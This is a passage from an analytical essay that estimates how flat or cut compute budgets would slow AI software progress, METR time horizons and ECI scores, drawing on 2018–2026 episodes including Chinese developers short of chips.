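The formula also assumes that researchers can always make up for missing compute at the same rate. This may be too optimistic, because ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting to use them.

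### What the past can't settle

Whitfill and colleagues' argument relies on compute and the time horizon both having grown steadily. Their equation explains this, but so would many others, because staff, revenue and spending on data have also grown quickly over the same years. If staff alone drove software progress, an exponent of about 2.3 on staff would reproduce software growth of 3x a year as well as an exponent of 0.67 on experiment compute does. Yet a developer that froze its compute and kept hiring would see a doubling time of 5.6 months if staff drove software progress and 12.5 months if experiment compute did.

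They ran an experimental check on a different part of their model. Within two families of AI models, they compared training compute with the time horizon while the methods stayed the same. The relationship was close to a power law, which supports their account of what training compute does. The check didn't test whether experiment compute produces better methods, which is the assumption that accounts for the difference between 12.5 months and 5.6. They call this assumption contestable and say they made it partly to keep their model simple.

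Researchers might also respond to a shortage of compute by looking for methods that need less of it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the usual example. Export controls limited its access to the best chips, and it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson accepts this as evidence that software can advance without frontier compute. He adds, however, that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at scale, and that 2.8 million chip-hours is still a large run.

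Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could speed up its own development, similarly objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He adds that software progress hasn't slowed even though the largest runs have become too expensive for most developers to do many of them. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading labs now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than a few years ago. Both could be right. If mid-sized experiments are enough, capping the largest run would do little harm to research, but freezing the whole research budget would stop those experiments from growing.

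Suppose researchers responded to a compute shortage by learning twice as much from each unit of experiment compute. With λ/β at 0.67, the equation implies that software efficiency would end up about 1.6 times as high as otherwise, but its growth rate would return to the same low level. To keep software improving 3x a year on a flat budget, researchers would have to learn, in every year of the freeze, 3.5 times as much from each unit of compute as they had the year before.

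## From effective compute to measured performance and dates

Effective compute is an input, but people use AI models for what they can do. How a spending freeze would affect that depends on how performance is measured. A test score can't rise above 100%, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) goes up by a certain number of points a year, and the time horizon grows exponentially, so only the time horizon has a meaningful doubling time.

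### Scores, points and hours

A model that answers half of a test's questions correctly can double its score only once. Researchers get around this with a statistical model like the one in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

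Here a describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Raising its ability one unit at a time increases that chance to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. The gains in the score shrink although ability rises steadily, so progress can appear to slow on a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved, even when it hasn't.

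The ECI puts models on a scale without such a ceiling. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* counts 37 benchmarks in it. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 75. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

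In Ho and colleagues' formula, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute. If ECI behaves the same way, each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points. At the illustrative rates from the first section, effective compute doubles about four times a year, so each doubling adds about 3.5 points.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates a model's time horizon by testing it on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them, and AI models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model may reliably succeed at some tasks of that length and reliably fail at others. GPT-5, for example,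 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How strongly the time horizon responds to compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that 1% more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%, an elasticity of about 0.454. Doubling compute therefore multiplies the horizon by 2^0.454, or 1.37. A developer needs 4.6 times as much effective compute, or 2.2 doublings, to double the horizon.

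Whitfill and colleagues got this estimate by comparing models that share the same methods but differ in compute, using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. For Llama, they measured the horizon on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. This gave them 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted a single slope to all the points but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

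The largest models fell somewhat short of the line. One plausible reason is that Meta used the same text to train every Llama 3.1 model, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). The largest model therefore had too little training text for its size and got less out of its compute. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have produced the same training loss. This raised the R² to 0.949, and the elasticity of 0.454 comes from these adjusted data.

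Some levelling off remained. A curve whose slope falls as compute grows fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, but more flexible curves nearly always fit better. Whitfill and colleagues say the evidence is consistent with a constant elasticity but not decisive.

If the elasticity is constant, the time horizon takes 2.2 times as long to double as effective compute does. The table converts the earlier results, using the long-run pace for the proportional model.

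| Measure | Budgets keep growing | Flat budget, software keeps its pace (independent model) | Flat budget, software slows with compute (proportional model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute doubles every | 3.0 months | 5.6 months | 12.5 months |
| Time horizon doubles every | 6.7 months | 12 months | 28 months |
| ECI rises each year by | 14 points | 7.6 points | 3.4 points |

The 6.7 months in the first column is close to METR's measurement over the longest period. METR (2026) reported in January that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days, or 6.4 months, since 2019. The calculation didn't use that trend, so the agreement is some evidence that the growth rates and the elasticity are about right, at least on average over those years.

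Whitfill and colleagues also use the elasticity to estimate how fast software improves:

growth rate of software = growth rate of time horizon / elasticity − growth rate of training compute

This method gives a continuous growth rate of 1.265, or 3.5x a year, with an interval of 0.667 to 3.614 (about 2x to 37x). Unlike the studies of pre-training, it includes the gains from post-training. Using METR's doubling time of 196 days and compute growth of 5.2x a year gives a similar 3.3x.

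The elasticity may still depend on task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that every tenfold increase in the time a human needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. Lengthening the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The same gain in effective compute would lengthen the horizon more in the 2-to-30-minute range, so extrapolating a trend that includes this range would overestimate progress on longer tasks.

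### Why later milestones slip more

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own projection of its computing costs, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old pace until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. To project the growth of the horizon, they multiplied future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth.

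In this forecast, AI models reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as on the old trend. The delay is seven years for one-month tasks at an 80% success rate, but only two years for one-week tasks at 50%.

A slowdown delays only the milestones that models would have reached after it begins. It stretches the time from its start to each of them by the same proportion, so later milestones slip by more years. If growth falls to a third of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away when the slowdown began takes three years, a delay of two, and one that was three years away takes nine, a delay of six.

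The next table shows this for a freeze that begins when the 50% horizon is 16 hours. It uses the illustrative growth rates and counts a month of work as 167 hours. The last column includes the first few years of the freeze, when software progress slows only gradually.

| Task length at 50% success | Budgets keep growing | Flat budget, independent model | Flat budget, proportional model |
|---|---|---|---|
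| One week (40 hours) | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |
| One month (167 hours) | 1.9 years | 3.5 years | 6.4 years |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 3.9 years | 7.1 years | 14.6 years |

A stricter success rate has the same effect as a longer task. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 4 hours in early 2026. Reaching 16 hours would take two more doublings, or about 13 months if the horizon doubles every 6.7 months. It would take two years on a flat budget in the independent model, and more than four and a half years at the long-run pace of the proportional model.

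Diminishing returns make the delays much longer. When Whitfill and colleagues used the curve that levels off, the delay before AI can do one-week tasks was seven years instead of two. If the elasticity falls as compute grows, each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the one before. A given milestone then needs more compute in total, and the developer must obtain more of it after the slowdown has begun. They therefore regard their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns do diminish. But the seven-year figure depends on a bend in the data from two families of models, and data from a third family could change it a lot.

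### What has happened since the forecast

Events in 2026 can test the forecast's starting pace, which now looks too slow, but not its projected slowdown, which doesn't begin until about 2028. METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That is the rate since 2024, while the seven-month rate is for the whole period since 2019. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* calculates that AI would reach one-month tasks by the end of 2027 on the faster trend and by the end of 2029 on the slower one.

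If the faster trend continues, models will reach one-month tasks before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the four-year delay would disappear, though milestones after 2028 would still come later. The spending projection is also more than a year old, and OpenAI has since planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. Spending growth could still slow after that, but the larger budget would make models more capable by then.

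Recent measurements are very noisy. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, when the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, but with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval is wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months might be a statistical artefact. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

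Errors in the human times could bias the results too. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for them might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% was possible. At four months per doubling, a 30% reduction is equivalent to losing about two months of progress, and a 60% reduction about five. Such a correction would shift milestone dates much less than the choice between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time.

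The pace is still fast without Opus 4.6 and the easy stretch that Fithian found. Lee gives a horizon of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Both are above 30 minutes, and the increase works out to a doubling every 3.7 months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 3.4 months on METR's central estimate and just under five months at the low end of its interval.

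METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in November. Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, reported that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

The ECI also fits the faster trend. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. This is only partly independent evidence, since the rule comes from models METR had already measured.

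### What a four-month doubling time implies

A quantity that doubles every four months has a growth rate of 2.08 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 4.58, the growth rate effective compute would need. If training compute grows 5.2x a year, it contributes 1.65 of this, which leaves 2.93 for software. Software efficiency would therefore have to improve by e^2.93, or nearly 19x, every year, which is far above the 3x in the base case and almost twice Anson Ho's best guess of 10x.

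The elasticity could be higher instead. If software improves only 3x a year, effective compute grows at a rate of 2.75, and the elasticity has to be 2.08/2.75, or about 0.76. With Ho's 10x, the elasticity would have to be about 0.53, not far from the estimate.

With a flat budget, the time horizon would still double every 5.5 months if software improves 19x a year and keeps doing so, because better software supplies most of the growth. If software improves 3x a year and the elasticity is 0.76, the doubling time rises to 7.3 months. If software improves 10x a year and the elasticity is 0.53, it is 5.9 months. In the proportional model, the doubling time eventually reaches about 17 months in all three cases, because software progress slows as much as compute growth does.

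A speed-up in the time horizon's growth also weakens the argument for a constant elasticity, which relies on steady growth in both compute and the horizon. If the horizon has grown much faster since 2024 while compute has kept its old pace, either the elasticity or the growth of software relative to compute has changed. Compute probably did keep its pace, since Epoch AI's estimate of 5x growth a year covers the whole period since 2020.

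Epoch AI found in April 2026 that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep. This held for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. A fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in recent training, or because Epoch AI had little data from before reasoning models.

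A general 19-fold yearly improvement in software should have raised the fourth index as well. The pattern fits better with training aimed at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. Both would make the horizon rise faster for a given amount of effective compute, which appears as a higher elasticity in this framework. Some of that gain may not last if developers run out of cheap ways to use more compute per answer.

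There is better evidence of very fast software progress at Anthropic. METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that its models' scores on the company's version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, which Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out.

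If Anthropic's effective compute had been growing at the illustrative rates, software would have to improve about 36x a year to make that growth 1.9 times as fast with compute growth unchanged. At the low end of METR's interval, software would have to improve 12x a year.

That number is within the range MIRI found for developers catching up with existing models, and Naam says much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

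An elasticity of 0.454 with software improving 3x a year reproduces the long-run trend but not the recent one. The faster recent pace seems more relevant to a freeze that begins now, so in the independent model the time horizon is more likely to double every six to seven months than every 12 months. Twelve months would become the better guess if the gains from reasoning turned out to be temporary.

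### The time horizon on real research

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. METR likens the people it times to new hires, who lack an experienced employee's background. The horizon on everyday work could be much shorter, and Naam argues that it is. Using companies' own data, he puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates that convert ECI scores into time horizons are 33 times as long as his OpenAI figure.

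A 33-fold gap is five doublings. If the horizon on real work doubled every four months, it would reach today's benchmark level in 20 months. With a doubling time of 7.3 months it would take about three years, and with one of 17 months about seven. A spending freeze would thus delay the date when AI can do a given amount of real research by more than it would delay the date when AI passes the corresponding benchmark.

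Naam also thinks the real horizon is growing much more slowly than forecasts imply, based on tasks that OpenAI's models completed at an 80% success rate between June and October. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports faster progress at lower success rates. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. At success rates of about a quarter to a third, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had begun to give them easier tasks of the same length.

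The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In METR's November update, models also had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can't easily train models on such work, because nobody can check the answers automatically. The Llama and Qwen data provide little evidence of how much extra compute would help there, so converting effective compute into dates is much less reliable for research that depends on judgment than for programming.

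## What happened when the largest training runs stopped growing

The independent and proportional models make different predictions about what happens when growth in all research compute slows, which nobody has yet observed. On three occasions since 2018, growth has slowed sharply in the largest runs or in the runs behind some developers' best models. But both models predict that software progress will continue at the same pace if only the largest run stops growing while experiments keep growing. These episodes can help distinguish between the two models only if growth in research compute slowed as well.

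### 2018 to 2021

In May 2018, OpenAI reported that compute in the largest experiments was doubling about every three and a half months, but the trend ended at about that time. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) collects estimates for the most ambitious projects from 2018 to 2021 and finds that compute doubled less than once, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required training a model with about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million.

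Readers disputed the estimate of the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II. An earlier calculation had given 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have roughly continued the trend. The 2021 note uses details from DeepMind's later paper and gives a twelfth of that figure. Another reader then pointed out that the note's calculation mixed up chips with the boards that carry them. Correcting this lowered the estimate to 6 × 10²² FLOP, which makes the stall look more severe.

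Epoch AI returned to the question in 2024 with much more data and found a milder slowdown. Training compute for models that ranked among the ten largest at release grew 5.3x a year on average from 2010 to 2024, but only 4.2x a year after about 2018. Part of the difference from the 2021 note comes from AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, two Go programs that used most of their compute to simulate games. They used far more compute than any other model in 2017, so the record for training compute barely rose while other developers caught up. Epoch AI excludes them as outliers, but with them included, growth after 2018 was 3.3x a year.

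Epoch AI isn't sure why growth slowed. It suggests that researchers before 2018 were using far less compute than was available, so they could expand quickly until their runs passed about 10²² FLOP. Beyond that, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware.

Training compute across all notable models, not just the largest, kept growing at 4.1x a year from 2010 to 2024, with no clear break. Language models started with far less compute than the record training run, but their compute grew 9.5x a year from mid-2017. The largest language models caught up only around 2020, when GPT-3 came out.

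Ben Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2018) had argued that OpenAI's trend was a reason to expect less from AI. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was less sustainable. Garfinkel expected progress to slow fairly soon and people to be underwhelmed by how far AI had come by then. He noted that people in other sciences usually take fast-growing inputs as bad news. Drug companies, for instance, worry that their research spending has grown exponentially while they have developed new drugs at only a steady rate.

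*On AI and Compute* (2019) replied that we should lower our estimate of AI's algorithms but not of its overall progress. Capability is hard to measure, so AI may have been more capable than it looked. Compute might also reach the level of the human brain before its growth stopped. The post estimated 18 years of a brain's computation at about 10²⁵ FLOP and predicted a training run of that size in under a year on the old trend, and within five years even if growth slowed. GPT-4's training run reached that size four years later. In the comments, the post's author conceded that Garfinkel would be right if people had already known roughly how capable AI was on some absolute scale and how fast it was improving.

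Garfinkel was right that the growth couldn't last, but it is hard to tell whether progress slowed as he expected. If software improved 1.7x a year, as Hernandez and Brown's figures imply, the fall in compute growth from nearly 11x to 4.2x a year should have slowed the growth of effective compute by about a third. Nobody had a general index of capability that could have shown this, and Epoch AI can extend the ECI back only to March 2022. The most impressive new results came from language models, whose compute was still growing very fast. Garfinkel had allowed for something like this, noting that the compute available to a typical talented researcher might matter more than the size of the largest project.

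In 2023 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that software had overtaken scaling as a source of AI progress. By the estimates he used, GPT-4 took only 10 to 20 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had six years earlier. The compute used for the largest models was doubling about every ten months, while the compute needed for a given accuracy in image classification was halving every nine. Those rates are almost equal, so to argue that software was improving considerably faster, he relied on a rough impression of language models, where the Chinchilla rule alone had cut the compute needed by perhaps a factor of four.

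His argument fits the years just after 2017 better than the years just before he wrote. Epoch AI puts GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, so training compute grew 4.5x a year between 2020 and 2023, faster than the usual estimate of 3x a year for software. Scaling had already resumed when he wrote, though the AlphaGo programs made its starting point look high.

This episode favours neither model. The record for the largest training run did not rise for a few years, but most researchers had more compute every year and software kept improving, as both models would predict.

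### 2025

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each generation of GPT, but it didn't do so for GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than that of GPT-4.5, which had come out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though it labels this figure speculative. That is about three times as much as GPT-4 used, or growth of 1.6x a year.

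Training compute for the best models stalled after GPT-4. Most of the leading models in the next two and a half years used less than three times GPT-4's compute. But the largest run in the industry kept growing. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, which is growth of 3.9x a year, but it scored lower on the ECI than GPT-5.

One reason was a shortage of chips. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by the news site Transformer, Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the next step in the old pattern, would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments.

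The other reason was that developers had found a cheaper way to improve models. Until late 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. In an Epoch AI illustration with round numbers, GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training would give similar performance after only $20 million of pre-training.

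OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, experiment compute and training data to do so, and was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

Larger training runs still produced better models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses eight Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute, then extends the trend to GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 scored on the trend or slightly above it. It disappointed many people mainly because reasoning models had become so much better for the money.

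Progress nevertheless sped up to the 14 ECI points a year noted earlier, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI scores GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, at 137.6 and GPT-5, released that August, at 150.

### Where the gains of 2025 came from

Reinforcement learning, longer answers and better data all contributed, but they arrived within the same few months, so Epoch AI's trends don't show how much each one contributed. Two models from DeepSeek allow a rough comparison. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024. Less than a month later, DeepSeek-R1, which adds reasoning training to V3, scored 139.7. That gain of 6.6 points is slightly more than the best models without reasoning gained in a year.

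In March 2025 DeepSeek released an updated V3 that scored 137.1 without writing out long reasoning before it answers. If the update changed only the post-training and its data, about four of the 6.6 points may not have required longer answers. The uncertainty intervals for these scores are several points wide, so the split could be quite different.

The jump was larger at OpenAI. GPT-4o scored 129.4 on the ECI in November 2024, and o1, probably built on GPT-4o, scored 142.7 in December. The next reasoning model, o3, used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1 and gained another 4.4 points. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) attributes most of that gain to reinforcement learning, on the grounds that o3's probable base model, GPT-4.1, was not much better than GPT-4o. But GPT-4.1 scores eight points higher than GPT-4o, so a better base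 may have contributed a good deal.

It is also unclear how much of this counts as software progress. Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, guesses that the reinforcement learning for o3 used about as much compute as GPT-4's pre-training. If so, part of the improvement came from more compute, and Epoch AI's $2 million example applies only to the earliest reasoning models. Reinforcement learning also needs environments, which are practice tasks with a way to check the answers. People built many of these by hand, and Redwood Research thinks this work is closer to buying data than to inventing algorithms.

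Reasoning models may not explain all of the acceleration. Epoch AI dates the change in the ECI's trend to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, though it dates a similar change in the time horizon to October. These dates are probably not very reliable. *Epoch AI's AI software progress* lists a study that found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks, so a large effect is plausible.

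Developers can't repeat that kind of gain indefinitely. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute after eight months, and after that it could keep growing only if the whole run did. Yet the ECI kept rising at about the same pace, reaching 166 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI had expected the final runs to start growing again, and they may have, but it gives no compute estimates for recent leading models such as GPT-5.5.

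The developers' total compute kept growing. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year. The projected rise in its research spending in 2025 would give it about 2.7 times as much compute if each dollar bought 1.49 times as much. OpenAI had much more compute for experiments while its final training run shrank.

Both models predict continued software progress in that situation. Events in 2025 are better evidence against a third view, that software progress requires ever larger final training runs. Even against that view, the evidence is limited, because reasoning training was an unusually large discovery and may work well only on AI models that are already large.

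### Developers short of chips

Chinese developers have had less access than American developers to the best chips, and their largest runs have grown more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of the top Chinese language models grew 2.9x a year from late 2021 to January 2025, compared with 4.8x elsewhere. Another way of fitting the data gives 3.5x and 4.3x.

We can use 2.9x and 4.8x to calculate how far behind these developers should fall. If software improves 3x a year for everyone, as in the independent model, their lag grows by 2.3 months every year. In the proportional model, their software also improves more slowly, and the lag grows by almost four months a year. Between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2026, the lag should have grown by 8 to 13 months.

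No such trend is visible. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare each of five Chinese models with the newest record-holder it outscored.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Newest record-holder it outscored | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini (September 2024) | 4 months |
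| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 4 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | o3-pro (June 2025) | 8 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 5 months |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026. The gap has widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The average difference in score is 8 points, which the frontier usually takes nearly seven months to gain, so the two measures of the gap don't agree very well.

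The gap looks even smaller on other measures. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, although private investment in AI was 23 times as high in the United States as in China. The lag in months is more informative because percentage scores bunch up near the maximum.

One part of this record, the leading Chinese open models, looks very much like a flat largest run. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in January 2025, and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ a year later. Most of the leading Chinese open models released in between fall in the same range. (Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took more, an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, but didn't score higher than its smaller sibling in the table.) Compute grew about 1.45x in a year, close to what better chips alone would provide on a flat budget. The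 best score rose by 8.5 points. On a flat budget, the independent model predicts a rise of 7.6 points a year, and the proportional model predicts 3.4 in the long run. The American frontier rose by about 12 points over the same period.

This is the best evidence for the independent model in any of the three episodes, but it probably overstates how well developers would do on their own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks how developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute stay so close. (Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, puts the American advantage at 10 to 100 times, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.)

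Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, probably helps most. Epoch AI's weak guess is that it can cut the compute needed several-fold. It also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But there is a limit to how much a small model can learn this way. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, while distilled models scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion.

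Developers also copy methods. After OpenAI released o1, several others built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls, attributes their position to talent, loopholes in the current controls and distillation.

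The Chinese results show how quickly a developer with few chips can follow the frontier, but they are weak evidence of how quickly the frontier would move if all developers were short of chips. A developer that stays a constant time behind the leaders progresses as fast as they do, and the leaders' compute grew quickly throughout. In a slowdown that affected every developer, there would be no better model to distill and no recent breakthrough by a richer competitor to copy.

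Growth in the followers' total compute may not have slowed much either. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, guesses that the overall compute gap has stayed about the same, and that this is why the lag has too. If the followers' experiment compute was growing about as fast as everyone else's, the proportional model would also predict steady software progress.

Original research would be a better test than catching up, and the evidence from it slightly favors the proportional model. DeepSeek has invented important methods, including GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. But Ho points out that many of the most notable advances, such as scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had far more compute. Those companies could also pay for more of the best researchers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

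### What a decisive test would need

Telling the models apart would require total research compute to grow more slowly at all the leading developers at once, including any that the others could copy. Ideally, hiring and data spending would continue as before, so that slower software progress could be traced to compute.

The slowdown would also have to last several years. If every developer froze its research budget, the two models' predictions would differ by only about 2 ECI points after one year, while the uncertainty on a single leading AI model's score is about 3 points in either direction. The difference would grow to 5 points after two years and 9 after three. These figures assume the illustrative rates and 3.5 ECI points per doubling of effective compute. Redwood Research expects AI progress to slow perhaps two to three years after compute growth does, which would make an early answer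 even less reliable. The training pauses of August and September 2026 were much too short to tell the two models apart.

If hardware spending levels off after 2027, as analysts forecast, that could come close to this test. The stock of AI chips would still grow quickly for a few years, so a clear result seems unlikely before about 2031.

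## Deep cuts, and flat budgets once AI does the research

In every case considered so far, developers keep at least the compute they had when the slowdown began, but they could also lose some of it. Falling investment alone would remove little compute for years, because owners keep running chips they have already paid for. However, a government could limit research compute by law, and a developer that rents its chips could run out of money to pay for them.

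In a 2026 simulation, a developer that loses nine-tenths of its research compute makes progress about 6 times slower than one whose compute stays constant, in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. This slowdown comes on top of the one from a freeze. The simulation uses a modified version of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research and how fast progress will be after that.

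### Adding up effective compute over time

Models of this kind usually multiply all the training compute a developer has ever used by the efficiency of its current software. The original AI Futures Model and an earlier model that Tom Davidson built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy both do this. The shortcut causes little error while compute grows steadily. But it fails when compute suddenly falls, because a better training method saves compute only in training done after its discovery.

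Suppose a developer has used 100 units of training compute, and its software then becomes three times as efficient. Over the next year, the developer uses either another 100 units or, after a tenfold cut, only 10. For simplicity, suppose software improves equally in both cases.

| Method | Effective compute without the cut | Effective compute with the cut | Growth rate slows by |
|---|---|---|---|
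| Add up each year's effective compute | 100 + 100 × 3 = 400 | 100 + 10 × 3 = 130 | 5.3x |
| Multiply total compute by current software | 200 × 3 = 600 | 110 × 3 = 330 | 1.5x |

Multiplying makes the slowdown look much too small. It more than triples the developer's effective compute, as if the developer had repeated all its old training with the new methods, when it has hardly trained anything since the cut.

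Applying the cut to the total instead would make the slowdown look too large. Effective compute would fall from 100 to 10 overnight, even though the developer would still have its best model and could train it further or use it for research.

The earlier calculations also multiplied compute by software efficiency, but for a single run, which uses roughly the same methods throughout. When compute and software both grow steadily, the sum over time grows at the same rate as that product, so the long-run doubling times for flat budgets still hold.

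### How large the slowdown is

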